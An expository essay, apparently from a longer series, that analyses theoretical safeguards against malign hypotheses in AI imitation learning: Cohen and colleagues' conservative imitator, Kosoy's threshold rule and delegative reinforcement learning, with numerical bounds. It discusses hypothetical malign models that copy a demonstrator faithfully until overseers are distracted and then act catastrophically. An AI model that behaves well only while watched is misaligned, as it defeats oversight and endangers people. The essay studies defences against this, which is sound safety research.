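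In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) compare the inverse of the true hypothesis's weight to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from. If such a share had more than a 1% chance of ever rising a hundredfold, an investor could buy it, wait for the rise and make money on average. By the same reasoning, an inverse weight that starts at 1/w reaches 1/α with a probability of at most α/w. Until it does, the true hypothesis has a weight above α, which is enough to keep it in the top set because the weights of all hypotheses sum to 1.

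The proof about questions starts with a learner that sees every action the demonstrator takes. Cohen and colleagues extend Poland and Hutter's error bound for MAP prediction, which uses only the single best hypothesis, to a weighted average of the best n. The expected total squared error of this average is at most 6/w + 3.

Suppose the average of the best ten hypotheses is close to the truth, and so is the average of the best nine. The tenth hypothesis accounts for the difference between the two averages, so if it has enough weight to affect the average noticeably, it must also be close to the truth. Every member of the top set has at least a share α of the weight in its average, so its squared error is at most a factor of order 1/α² larger than that of the averages. There are at most 1/α members, which adds another factor of 1/α, so the total squared error of the top set is at most (24/w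 + 12)/α³.

Hypotheses that are all close to the truth are also close to each other, so the probability θ of asking is small. If the learner saw every action, this argument would bound the sum of θ². But it sees the demonstrator act only with probability θ, so the argument bounds the sum of θ × θ², or θ³. Cohen and colleagues call their route to the result fairly circuitous and are unsure whether the dependence on α can be improved.

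### What happens to a malign hypothesis

Suppose a malign hypothesis about the clerk makes its first false prediction on some transfer. The true hypothesis gives the right account probability 1, and the malign one gives the wrong account probability 1. The lowest probability given to each account is therefore zero, so the learner is certain to ask the clerk. The clerk names the right account, and the malign hypothesis loses all its weight.

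As long as the true hypothesis is in the top set, the malign hypothesis's weight and the number of other hypotheses that agree with it do not affect the outcome, unlike in a majority vote or a Bayesian mixture.

A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* tried to construct a counterexample with ten billion hypotheses of equal prior weight, where all but the true one describe planners with goals of their own. Each planner expects a person with a hammer to smash the machine if it misbehaves, so it does exactly what the demonstrator would do until the person is distracted. Then all the planners choose the action that kills the person. The commenter worried that the learner would no longer be asking questions by then. Cohen replied that questions become infrequent but remain well timed, because they depend on what the malign hypotheses predict. While those hypotheses match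 the demonstrator, the learner doesn't need to ask, and it asks as soon as they deviate.

This reply works only if α is small enough. The commenter calculated that with an α of 10^-4, the top set contains only 10,000 of the ten billion tied hypotheses. The true one is probably not among them, in which case the person dies without being asked. If α is below 10^-10, the top set contains all ten billion and the learner asks.

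A malign hypothesis can still have some influence on choices between actions that the demonstrator might take anyway. Suppose the clerk would choose each of two actions with probability 0.5, and a malign hypothesis in the top set gives them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. The learner takes the actions with the lowest probabilities, 0.3 and 0.5, and asks the clerk with the remaining probability of 0.2. The clerk's answers are evenly split, so the overall probabilities shift from 0.5 each to 0.4 and 0.6. Cohen describes such a shift as something a malign hypothesis could still attempt if it could not avoid triggering a question.

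While the true hypothesis is in the top set, the shift can raise an action's overall probability to at most 1 + θ times its probability under the demonstrator. The proofs of the last two theorems combine this factor over all steps. The limit on unlikely events is weak because the limit on questions holds only on average, and a rare event might coincide with an unusually long run of questions.

### The restaurant experiment

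Cohen and colleagues also ran the algorithm on a small invented problem. The demonstrator works for a travel agency and chooses restaurant features for three clients. For each recommendation, she decides which of four features the restaurant should have: plenty of vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities, and a look that suits Instagram. She says yes to each at random, with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1 that depends on the client and the feature. Each of the twelve probabilities has three possible values, so there are 3^12, or 531,441, hypotheses.

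At each step, the first client needs a recommendation with probability 1/4, and the other two with probability 1/16 each. A client quits if their recommendations so far are more than 100 times as likely under some other set of probabilities as under the right one. A client who insists on a Michelin star therefore quits after being recommended a single restaurant without one.

With α set to 10^-14, the learner asked an average of 486.75 questions (± 52.63) per run over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, and no client quit. The clients need about 12,300 recommendations per run, so the demonstrator made only about 4% of them. If all hypotheses start with equal weight, the probability that the true one ever leaves the top set is at most about five in a billion.

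At step 1,000 of one run, the learner was still very cautious. For one combination of answers for the second client, the hypotheses in the top set gave probabilities between 0.11 and 0.44, and the learner used the lowest, 0.11.

The experiment shows that the algorithm can learn from few questions when the hypotheses are easy to tell apart. It does not test the defence against malign hypotheses, because none of the 531,441 hypotheses is malign. Each keeps the same twelve probabilities forever, so none can predict well for a long time and then change its predictions.

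### The pessimistic agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) introduced the idea of preparing for the worst case among plausible hypotheses. It used the idea to design a reinforcement learner, an agent that tries to collect as much reward as possible. The agent's hypotheses describe how the world responds to its actions. The designer chooses a number β, such as 0.95, and the agent takes the most probable hypotheses until their combined posterior weight exceeds β. It then works out each plan's expected reward under the least favourable of these hypotheses for that plan, and follows the plan with the highest result.

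Such an agent avoids anything new, so it would explore very little. Cohen and Hutter therefore add a mentor who can act on its behalf. At each step, the agent samples one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor from its posterior, and calculates the reward the mentor would get if both were true. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case reward is zero, the mentor chooses the action. In the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor tends to zero.

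Their main safety theorem gives an upper bound on the probability that the agent ever makes a given event happen for the first time without the mentor choosing the action. The bound is (1 − β)/(c × w), where w is the prior weight of the true hypothesis about the world and c is a constant that depends on the event.

The proof uses a false hypothesis that agrees with the truth until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Before the event, the ratio of their weights stays fixed at c. If β is close enough to 1, the agent always considers the false hypothesis. Any plan that would cause the event then has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or defers to the mentor. Such hypotheses are the usual source of danger in this field, but here they protect against catastrophes that the designers don't know how to describe.

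The pessimistic agent does not copy its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose heads or tails, and heads earns twice as much reward as tails. Whatever the value of β, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time. The results about reward and deferring hold only in the limit, so they give no bound for any finite time. Cohen and colleagues obtained finite bounds by studying imitation instead of reward. Their proof uses the fact that α caps the number of hypotheses in the top set at 1/α, whereas β sets no such cap.

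The agent that Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) propose in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* also has both parts of this design. According to *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026), it makes pessimistic predictions and uses its value estimates to decide when a mentor should take over.

### The claim to have solved inner alignment

Inner alignment is the problem of ensuring that training does not produce a model with aims of its own, often called a mesa-optimizer. A malign hypothesis is the Bayesian version of such a model. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* said that the imitation learner limits what mesa-optimizers could accomplish, but that eliminating them in practice might not be easy. In the discussion, Cohen claimed to have solved the problem only in theory, for idealised Bayesian reasoning.

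Hubinger, who coined the term "inner alignment", first objected that the result avoided the problem by assuming a perfect Bayesian model, since nobody can guarantee that training will produce one. He withdrew this objection when another commenter pointed out that Bayesian updating in the result represents the training process, and the hypotheses represent the models that training might select. He still doubted that the method would carry over to neural networks.

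Another commenter objected that an imitator cannot do much better than the person it copies, so developers would have a strong incentive to build something else. Cohen replied that inner alignment is a problem of prediction, and that one could combine a safe predictor with a perfect planner because such a planner adds no aims of its own.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) worked out one such combination in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. A planner seeks reward, but its relative entropy from the imitator's cautious probabilities must stay below a limit. As long as the true hypothesis is in the top set, those probabilities never exceed the demonstrator's, so a planner that stays within the limit for the imitator also stays within it for the demonstrator. The planner may have to leave some actions to a person, because the cautious probabilities can rule out every action.

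The theory still depends on realizability. The post argues that this is less of a problem for imitation than for an agent that must model a world containing itself, because the imitator can be larger than the demonstrator. But Cohen and colleagues concede that a computational model of a demonstrator will always differ somewhat from the real one. They consider it plausible that a close approximation would be enough, but have not proved it. A commenter on the post noted that the method does not address malign hypotheses that act through the physical side effects of computation rather than through their predictions.

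Choosing α is also difficult. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting it a few orders of magnitude below w, but the designer does not know w, and they can offer no general guidance on estimating it. Bengio and colleagues show the effects of a poor choice in a simulated game where an agent repeatedly picks one of ten options and a reward above a threshold causes an explosion. A safety filter blocks an option if any hypothesis in the top set gives too high a probability of an explosion. The filter blocked few options when α was close to 1, and explosions were frequent. When α was close to 0, it blocked almost everything, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little.

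According to the post, the bounds could probably be made much tighter. Because α must be smaller than w, the limit S is at least of order 1/w⁴, a dependence that Cohen and colleagues call disappointing. As a partial remedy, they suggest letting the demonstrator act for a while at the start, then using the resulting posterior weights as the new prior. This remedy relies on the same informal argument about early learning that Cohen gave Christiano, and it would not remove malign hypotheses.

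## What the bounds say when realistic numbers are put in

The limits on the number of questions grow as 1/w or even 1/w⁴, so their practical value depends on how small w is. Under a simplicity prior, the length of the true hypothesis in bits determines w. In the discussion below *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano suggested, without deriving the figure, that the true hypothesis about a person probably has a prior weight below 2^(−10^14). He later supposed models of a trillion bits, a hundredth of the length that figure implies.

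### How many bits a person takes

A length of 10^14 bits is within common estimates of how much a brain can store. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes Alan Turing's range of 10^10 to 10^15 bits, and also gives a range of 10^12 to 10^15 bits that assumes each synapse stores one bit. But neuroscientists do not know exactly how synapses encode information. Some synapses may hold several bits by varying in strength, and neighbouring synapses are not fully independent.

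A trillion bits is the size of a large neural network, one with 62.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) that take up 16 bits each. Much of that space holds no information. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained language models on random data, which a model can only memorise, and found that the models stored at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits across several studies. At 3.6 bits, a network needs about 280 billion parameters to hold a trillion bits and 28 trillion to hold 10^14.

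Storage capacity is only a rough guide to description length. A hypothesis has to predict what a person does, which may not require all of the person's memories. A short program can also generate a much longer one. Christiano argued that because people are compressible, the shortest hypothesis about a person would probably be a program that works out a second program and then runs it. But realizability requires a hypothesis that is exactly right in every situation, including those that never arise.

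Estimates based on behaviour are much lower. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate by Zheng and Meister that a person's total output is about 10 bits per second, although their senses take in about 10^9. The lower figure is contested, and speech alone carries about 39 bits per second. At 10 bits per second, someone awake 16 hours a day produces about 17 billion bits in 80 years. A hypothesis that listed everything this person did would be about 6,000 times shorter than Christiano's figure, but it would be useless if the person's life had gone even slightly differently.

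### Three bounds at four lengths

The table applies three of the bounds to a hypothesis from the restaurant experiment, a 100-bit hypothesis and Christiano's two figures. S is the limit for the conservative imitator, and it is always more than 24 × k / w⁴, where k is the number of possible actions. The last column leaves out the constants in S.

| Length of the true hypothesis | Mistakes by a majority vote, log2(1/w) | Questions if no mistake is allowed, about 1/w | Order of the imitator's limit S, 1/w⁴ |
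|---|---|---|---|
| 19 bits (restaurant experiment) | 19 | 531,441 | 8 × 10^22 |
| 100 bits | 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 2.6 × 10^120 |
| 10^12 bits | 10^12 | 10^(3 × 10^11) | 10^(1.2 × 10^12) |
| 10^14 bits | 10^14 | 10^(3 × 10^13) | 10^(1.2 × 10^14) |

The logarithmic bound is useful in the first two rows. A system that makes at most 100 mistakes in its lifetime might be safe to use if no single mistake is a catastrophe. But 100 bits is only about twelve characters of text, far too little to describe a bank clerk, and even at that length the limit on questions is too high to be useful.

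At 10^14 bits, even the logarithmic bound gives no useful assurance. A learner that made one mistake every second would take more than three million years to reach it. If a person's lifetime behaviour amounts to 17 billion bits, the learner could get every bit wrong and stay far below the limit. Even at a trillion bits, the limit is about 60 times that lifetime total. The bound on the number of questions depends on 1/w, which at 10^14 bits has 30 trillion digits.

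### The theorems applied to the restaurant experiment

The restaurant experiment makes it possible to compare the theorems with what the algorithm actually did. Cohen and colleagues used 531,441 hypotheses and set α to 10^-14. There are 17 possible actions: 16 combinations of restaurant features, and doing nothing when no client needs a recommendation. If all the hypotheses start with equal weight,

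S = 17 × (24 × 531,441 + 12) / (10^-14)³ ≈ 2.2 × 10^50.

S bounds the sum of θ³, but over 32,768 steps that sum cannot exceed 32,768 even if the learner asks at every step. The corresponding bound on the expected number of questions in one run, S^(1/3) × t^(2/3), is about 6 × 10^19, while the learner asked about 487 questions. The theorem does not rule out asking at every step until the run is longer than 2.2 × 10^50 steps, which would take about 7 × 10^42 years at one step per second.

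A larger α would not help much. If α were one hundredth of w, the true hypothesis would still stay in the top set with probability at least 99%, and S would be about 3 × 10^31. Even if α were equal to w, which would remove that guarantee, S would be 3 × 10^25.

The theorem on preserving unlikeliness is just as weak here. Its limit is below 1 only if the event's probability under the demonstrator is less than about e^(-6 × 10^19). No possible event in this experiment is that rare, because even the least probable run of 32,768 steps, in which the rarer clients make every request and always get the least likely recommendation, has a probability of at least about e^(-235,000). The theorem therefore gives no information about any event that the demonstrator could cause.

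A much cruder argument gives a much better bound than the theorem. As long as the true hypothesis is in the top set, the imitator is at most twice as likely as the demonstrator to take any given action. Over 32,768 steps, the imitator is therefore at most 2^32,768 times as likely as the demonstrator to cause a given event. This bound is below 1 only for events with a probability under about 10^-9,864 under the demonstrator, which is still far too small to be of practical use.

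The guarantee is much stronger for events that the demonstrator would never cause, such as denying a Michelin star to a client who insists on one. The limit of five in a billion applies to these events regardless of S. But it requires the demonstrator's probability of causing the event to be exactly zero, so it does not cover a demonstrator who might slip once in a million years.

To see why the number of questions is small, suppose the true probability that a client wants some feature is 1/3 and a false hypothesis gives 2/3. Each answer either doubles or halves the ratio of the true hypothesis's weight to the false one's. Two thirds of the answers double it, so each answer raises the ratio by a third of a bit on average. The false hypothesis leaves the top set when its weight falls to about 10^-14 of the true one's. That is a change of 46.5 bits, which takes about 140 answers per client,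 or 420 for three clients. The actual number is slightly higher because the learner has to wait for the slowest of each client's four features.

By this calculation, making α a thousand times smaller would multiply S by a billion but add only about 90 questions. The number of questions grows with the logarithm of 1/α because the hypotheses are easy to tell apart and never change their predictions. *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* notes a similar effect for MAP prediction, where the error can be exponentially smaller than the worst case if the hypotheses and their weights meet certain regularity conditions.

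Cohen also thought the proofs were looser than they needed to be. Christiano had asked how many questions it would take to keep the probability of catastrophe within a factor of 1 + ε of the demonstrator's. Cohen replied that he had not proved such a bound, and that his closest one had a constant factor of about 40 and depended on w. He was 75% confident that this was a weakness of the proof technique and not of the algorithm.

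Results that beat the bound can still be misleading. In Bengio and colleagues' game with explosions, the safety filter has 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses, so the theorem guarantees nothing once α exceeds about 0.001. With larger values of α, the filter still overestimated the danger of an option much more often than the theorem guaranteed. But when an option had a 50% chance of causing an explosion, a filter with a large α usually underestimated the danger, so the good overall result came from the less dangerous options.

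### Choosing α

In commenter Koen Holtman's case of ten billion planners waiting for a person to be distracted, an α of 10^-4 is too large. It is a million times w, so the theorem about the top set gives no guarantee. If ties are broken at random, the true hypothesis has only a one-in-a-million chance of being among the 10,000 in the top set.

The learner's earlier behaviour would not reveal the problem, because it asks no questions before the fatal step, whether α is 10^-4 or 10^-11. A designer who saw the questions stop might conclude that learning was complete.

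Holtman also considered what happens after the person dies. The learner's hypotheses now predict different next actions, so it asks for help, and the dead demonstrator does nothing. Repeated non-responses gradually eliminate every hypothesis that predicted anything else. The learner ends up perfectly imitating the dead demonstrator by doing nothing.

Even if α is small enough for the learner to ask in time, the theorem allows an enormous number of questions, as the table shows for a choice between two actions.

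| α | Proved probability that the truth always stays in the top set | Limit S |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-4 | no guarantee | 5 × 10^23 |
| 10^-11 | at least 90% | 5 × 10^44 |
| 10^-12 | at least 99% | 5 × 10^47 |
| 10^-13 | at least 99.9% | 5 × 10^50 |

Each tenfold reduction in the risk of losing the truth multiplies S by a thousand and raises the limit on questions in a run of fixed length by a factor of ten. In this example, one question is enough for any of the three smaller values. If each planner struck at a different time, the learner might need almost ten billion questions.

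A better theorem could not justify a much larger α in every case. Bengio and colleagues show this with two hypotheses that disagree only about the first observation. Suppose the true hypothesis has a prior weight w of 1/1,000 and gives that observation a probability of 1%, while the false one gives it 100%. The observation then has a 1% chance of occurring. If it does, the true hypothesis's weight drops to about 1/100,000 and stays there, because the two hypotheses agree about everything afterwards. To keep the true hypothesis in the top set even then, α has to be about a hundred times smaller than w.

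Long hypotheses make it very hard to choose α well. A designer who underestimates the true hypothesis's length by ten bits will set α about a thousand times too high. If the hypothesis is a trillion bits long, ten bits is only one part in a hundred billion of its length. By comparison, estimates of how much a brain can store differ by a factor of 100,000.

To be safe, a designer could assume the longest estimate, 10^15 bits, but α would then have to be below 2^(−10^15). The number of answers needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, but that logarithm would now be more than 10^15. Even in the restaurant experiment, where each answer provides a third of a bit, the learner would need about 3 × 10^15 answers for each client.

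A constant stream of questions would also tempt operators to raise α. Cohen mentioned this as one of the few ways a malign hypothesis could still succeed when α is low enough. It could keep predicting correctly until the operators lost patience, perhaps after a billion questions.

### The weight after pre-training

Cohen expected ordinary data to eliminate most false hypotheses quickly. He therefore argued that the relevant weight is the true hypothesis's weight after this early elimination, rather than 2 to the power minus 10^14.

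Cohen and colleagues propose pre-training in which the demonstrator takes every action at the start, which would produce this phase deliberately. If half of the hypotheses by weight confidently predict one action and the other half confidently predict another, observing the demonstrator's action once nearly doubles the true hypothesis's weight. Thirty such observations would raise it by a factor of a billion. But if only one false hypothesis disagrees with the true one at each step, the true hypothesis's weight barely rises.

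10^14 bits require 10^14 doublings, and the demonstrator's behaviour has to supply the evidence for them. At 10 bits per second, one person would need about 6,000 lifetimes to produce that evidence. A million people could produce it in about six months. Pre-training might therefore still work if it drew on the behaviour of a great many people and the true hypothesis described all of them. With much less data, shorter hypotheses that fit equally well would keep most of the weight, and the learner would be relying on approximations.

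Suppose pre-training succeeds and leaves 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses, one of which is true. If they all make definite predictions, a learner that asks whenever any two disagree needs to ask at most 999 more questions. This is the strongest form of Cohen's reply, because a limit that looked absurd at the start becomes a number of questions that a bank could easily answer as a routine part of running the system.

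The theorems about the conservative imitator do not benefit nearly as much. Even if the true hypothesis had half of the total weight after pre-training, a choice between two actions with an α of 0.005 would give

S = 2 × (24/0.5 + 12) / 0.005³ = 960 million.

The learner could then ask a question at every one of the next 960 million steps without violating the theorem, although pre-training gives good reason to expect it to ask few.

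Whether pre-training can raise the truth's weight depends on the competing hypotheses. Bengio and colleagues prove that when observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the truth's posterior weight tends to 1 as long as its prior weight is above zero and no other hypothesis is identical to it, so the size of the prior weight doesn't matter in the long run. Malign hypotheses don't fit this setting because they change their predictions when the right occasion comes. As Cohen and colleagues note, no amount of data from before then counts against them.

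The numbers support Christiano's view that the early phase of learning needs its own proof. If pre-training raises the truth's weight from 2^(-10^14) to 1/1,000, it accounts for all but ten of the 10^14 bits. The theorems about questions and the top set apply only after that. A designer needs to know how large the weight will be by then to choose α, but the estimate rests on an informal argument.

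Christiano also expected the true hypothesis to have a low weight even after pre-training, so he asked for a theorem that does not depend on that weight alone. Such a theorem might use the idea that hypotheses which try hard to cause a sneaky catastrophe are rather strange, so there may not be many of them. He suspected that the theorem would also have to avoid assuming realizability.

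## Kosoy's rule: making the number of questions depend on a ratio

Vanessa Kosoy sketched an answer to Christiano's request in the same discussion, below *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. In her rule, the number of questions depends mainly on the malign-to-true ratio, the total prior weight of malign hypotheses divided by the prior weight of the true one. If this ratio is small enough, the learner can avoid most of the questions that the true hypothesis's small prior weight would otherwise require.

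### The rule

Suppose a learner copies a bank clerk who approves or refuses payments, and every hypothesis makes definite predictions. The designer supplies two numbers. The true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ, and all malign hypotheses together have a prior weight of at most ε. Before it starts, the learner discards every hypothesis with a prior weight below δ. For each payment, it adds up the prior weights of the remaining hypotheses on each side and does one of three things:

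- If one side outweighs the other by more than ε, it takes that side's action.
- If all the remaining hypotheses agree, it does what they predict.
- Otherwise it asks the clerk and discards every hypothesis that was wrong.

The learner never rescales the weights, so ε remains a valid limit however many hypotheses it has discarded.

A commenter explained why malign hypotheses cannot determine the outcome. Suppose ε is 0.1, and the hypotheses that predict approval weigh 0.30 against 0.15 for refusal. Even if every malign hypothesis predicts approval, the other hypotheses that predict it still weigh at least 0.20, which is more than the 0.15 for refusal. A learner with no malign hypotheses would therefore have approved the payment too, and Kosoy assumes that such a learner is safe. If all the remaining hypotheses agree, the true one is among them.

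With eight equally weighted hypotheses, only one of them malign, ε is 1/8. The learner follows a majority of five to three, because one malign hypothesis could not have produced that majority. It asks only when the hypotheses split evenly, which can happen when eight, four or two remain, so it asks at most three questions. In Christiano's example of the eight transfers, all seven false hypotheses are malign and ε is 7/8. Even a seven-to-one split is too close for the learner to follow the majority, so it asks at every disagreement and may need seven questions.

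### Counting the questions

Let W be the total weight of the remaining hypotheses. When the learner asks a question, the weights of the two sides differ by at most ε, so the heavier side weighs at most (W + ε)/2. The answer eliminates one side, so each question cuts W roughly in half while W is much larger than ε. About log2(1/ε) questions therefore bring W down to around ε.

After that, a question may eliminate only one hypothesis. But each remaining hypothesis weighs at least δ, so there are at most about ε/δ of them. The total number of questions is at most about

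log2(1/ε) + ε/δ.

With ε = 2^-10 and δ = 2^-20, this gives 10 + 1,024 = 1,034 questions. The exact limit is slightly higher because the halving slows down as W approaches ε. After 19 questions, W is at most ε + 2δ, which leaves room for 1,026 hypotheses. The learner then needs at most 1,025 more questions, or 1,044 in total. If it asked at every disagreement, it might need more than a million.

| ε | δ | Questions while the weight halves | Questions while hypotheses fall one by one |
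|---|---|---|---|
| 2^-10 | 2^-20 | 10 | 1,024 |
| 2^-10 | 2^-110 | 10 | 1.3 × 10^30 |
| 2^-(10^12 − 10) | 2^-(10^12) | 10^12 | 1,024 |

In the middle row the ratio is 2^100. If all eight billion people on Earth each answered one question per second, they would need about five trillion years to answer that many.

In the last row, the true hypothesis is a trillion bits long and the ratio is only 1,024. The learner rules out hypotheses one by one for only 1,024 questions, but the halving phase can take a trillion questions. Kosoy's rule removes the dependence on 1/w but leaves the dependence on log(1/w), so a learner with such long hypotheses would still need extensive pre-training.

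Christiano thought the linear dependence on the weight of malign hypotheses was probably unavoidable. But the ratio is only an upper limit on how many malign hypotheses can weigh as much as the true one. As Cohen pointed out, a single malign hypothesis with n times the weight of the true one takes one question to stop, not n.

### Testing the assumptions

The designer has to know δ and ε in advance. If δ is too high, the learner discards the true hypothesis at the start, and if ε is too low, malign hypotheses can change the outcome of the vote. Choosing a lower δ to be cautious can lead to many more questions, because lowering it by ten bits multiplies ε/δ by 1,024. Kosoy admits that finding the two numbers is not easy, but she expects any alignment method to have such parameters.

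She also assumes that any predictor built only from non-malign hypotheses is safe, and says she would like a formal justification for this. A hypothesis can be dangerous without being malign. "The clerk approves every payment" is a short rule with no aim of its own, but following it could ruin the bank. The conservative imitator of Cohen and colleagues would ask the clerk in such a case, because the true hypothesis makes a different prediction. Kosoy's learner asks fewer questions because it overrules the true hypothesis when that hypothesis is in a small enough minority. When the learner acts without asking, it doesn't see what the clerk would have done, so it can repeat a non-malign majority's mistake indefinitely.

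In a separate comment, Kosoy called a similar assumption "cheating". A sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each action comes from a different harmless hypothesis. For example, one hypothesis predicts that the clerk will raise a customer's transfer limit, another that the clerk will accept a new payee, and a third that the clerk will approve a large transfer to an existing payee. Each step could be reasonable on its own, but together the steps could empty the account.

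Kosoy suggests assuming instead that any dangerous strategy is complex relative to the demonstrator, meaning that describing it takes many extra bits even given a description of the demonstrator. She has not shown that the rule works under this assumption. She also notes that an action by the AI and the same action by the user are physically different events, and that an attacker might exploit this difference. Cohen and colleagues exclude this possibility with their fairness condition.

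The rule also assumes that replacing a safe action with a question never makes things worse. Kosoy says this assumption "can and should be questioned". A bank can hold a payment while the clerk thinks, but a system controlling a moving car may not have time to wait.

Finally, the sketch assumes two possible actions and deterministic hypotheses. Kosoy is fairly sure that removing these restrictions is mostly a technical complication. But the count relies on every question eliminating at least one hypothesis, and if people act partly at random, an answer may only make some hypotheses less likely. Another difficulty, raised by the commenter who explained the rule, is that probabilities can shrink towards zero and still have an infinite sum. Suppose a hypothesis misdirects a payment with probability 1/t on day t. It becomes steadily harder to tell from the truth, but the expected number of misdirected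 payments grows without limit.

### Christiano's response

Christiano agreed that the rule settles how many questions a Bayesian learner needs if the person it copies is deterministic. For people who act partly at random, he expected but did not prove a limit of order (ε/δ)², because malign hypotheses could make many small changes to the probabilities. That limit would be about a million questions for a ratio of 1,024, and about 10^60 for a ratio of 2^100.

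He saw three big open problems. One was the size of the ratio, which he thought had a significant probability of being 2^100 or more.

Another was the amount of computation required. Christiano expected efficient algorithms to run a single hypothesis most of the time, as in MAP prediction. A learner that compares all the serious candidates might need ε/δ times as much computation for each prediction. With a ratio of 1,024, a prediction that costs a cent would cost about ten dollars. Kosoy replied that an efficient algorithm can probably consider several plausible hypotheses without running all of them. Her evidence is that the malign hypothesis is an efficient program, yet it must represent both the truth and the false prediction it will make. She added that she could only speculate about whether neural networks can do the same.

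His third problem was that all the aligned systems might stop to ask at the same moment. A society that depends on such systems for most of its work might not survive a pause that a single bank could. Kosoy answered that people could begin with a single AI project that researches how to organise the world, rather than with trillions of robots under human oversight, and that the project would improve on any solution people could devise themselves.

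### Delegative reinforcement learning

Kosoy had already proved a theorem about a learner that asks for help. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) studies an agent that seeks reward in a world with traps, states that permanently reduce the reward it can get. Suppose one button gives one unit of reward every day, and another leads to a state where the agent never gets reward again. An agent that doesn't know which button is which cannot be sure of avoiding the trap by itself.

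Kosoy's agent can hand any decision to an advisor. It starts with N equally weighted hypotheses, each describing how the world responds to actions and how the advisor behaves. She assumes that the advisor never enters a trap and that, in every state, it takes an action that is best in the long run with probability greater than some minimum q. If q is 0.1, the advisor may choose worse actions in almost nine decisions out of ten, as long as the resulting losses are not permanent.

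The agent draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior, follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a while, then draws again. It takes an action only if the advisor would sometimes take that action under every remaining hypothesis, and otherwise it delegates. While the true hypothesis remains, a malign hypothesis cannot lead the agent into a trap, because under the true hypothesis the advisor would never take the action that leads there.

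The agent discards any hypothesis whose posterior weight falls below a threshold η. This lets it take calculated risks, since otherwise one very improbable hypothesis could keep blocking an action. The probability of discarding the true hypothesis is at most about η × N, so η has to be well below 1/N.

Each delegation gives the agent an amount of information of at least order η × q, and it starts with an uncertainty of ln N. The expected number of delegations is therefore at most of order

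ln N / (η × q).

With 1,000 hypotheses and q = 0.1, setting η = 1/100,000 keeps the risk of discarding the true hypothesis to about 1% and gives a limit on the order of seven million delegations. Because η must be below 1/N, the limit grows faster than 1/w, as it would if the designer knew nothing about how rare malign hypotheses are.

The main theorem is a regret bound, a limit on how far the agent's expected reward falls short of the best possible. If H is roughly the number of future steps the agent cares about, the shortfall, as a fraction of the maximum reward, is at most of order

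N^(3/2) / H^(1/4).

This leaves out a logarithm and factors that depend on q, the number of actions and the loss from recoverable errors. A horizon 10,000 times longer reduces the limit tenfold, but if the number of hypotheses doubles, the horizon must be 64 times longer to keep the limit the same. With 1,000 hypotheses, N^(3/2) and H^(1/4) are equal only when the horizon is 10^18 steps. The proof covers only worlds with finitely many states and actions, and the designer has to choose the agent's settings for a particular horizon.

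The agent can become much better than its advisor. For example, if no action leads to a trap, an advisor that acts at random meets Kosoy's conditions, yet with a long enough horizon the agent learns to act almost as well as possible. By contrast, Cohen and colleagues' learner is meant only to imitate its demonstrator.

In return, Kosoy needs stronger assumptions about the advisor. Cohen asked what happens if the advisor falls into a trap with probability one in a billion. Kosoy confirmed that the theorem then places no limit on the agent's risk, because it assumes a probability of exactly zero. She said the result would be straightforward to extend to advisors whose risk is far below q. Cohen wanted a limit on the ratio between the agent's risk and the advisor's that would hold without the designer knowing either risk. Kosoy had not derived one for this setting.

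She gave a partial answer for a related version. If the advisor's risk in each round is roughly e^(−β), the limit on the agent's risk over its whole horizon is proportional to 1/β. Reducing the advisor's risk from one in a million to one in a trillion therefore only halves the limit on the agent's risk.

That version developed from *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In that paper, the advisor knows both the world and the reward, while the agent knows neither, and the advisor must be more likely to choose the best action than any other. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* relaxes this condition but lets the agent observe the reward. *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* also allows the advisor to lose some long-term value in dangerous states, so that an AI could learn to avert disasters its operator cannot.

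*New paper* (2019), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a result that Kosoy left out of the paper for lack of space. Under certain assumptions, nobody can tamper with the agent's reward or advice, and even the advisor cannot cause it.

### Kosoy's later work

Kosoy's later research agenda, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), gives no theorem for the threshold rule and still lists traps as an open problem. Even with a few deterministic hypotheses, approximating the best plan in a world with traps is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method works in every case. One proposal is to start from actions known to be safe and use them to discover others. But if the learner considers a rich set of hypotheses, it can at best identify new safe actions approximately.

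The agenda deals with malign hypotheses mainly by changing the prior. Kosoy conjectures that two agents of a suitable kind will reach similar conclusions if they live in the same universe, start with similar priors and share most of their evidence. Ordinary Bayesian agents need not agree, because each one's hypotheses describe its own observations. An influential AI might then think it is probably in a simulation, while its less influential user thinks they probably are not. If the conjecture is true and applies to people, an AI would not adopt a malign hypothesis that its user would reject on the same evidence. The conjecture is still informal. In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, she also considers an "atheist prior" that would exclude simulation hypotheses, but warns that it might be very hard to construct.

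In more recent papers on other questions, Kosoy has introduced "ambiguous online learning", where a learner may give several answers at once, and has worked on regret bounds for hypotheses that specify a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Such hypotheses can describe part of the world and leave the rest open, so they might eventually remove the need for realizability. The *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* links to her lectures on statistical learning theory from October 2025 and a call for students from January 2026, but not to a proof of the threshold rule.

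## How much prior weight malign hypotheses might have

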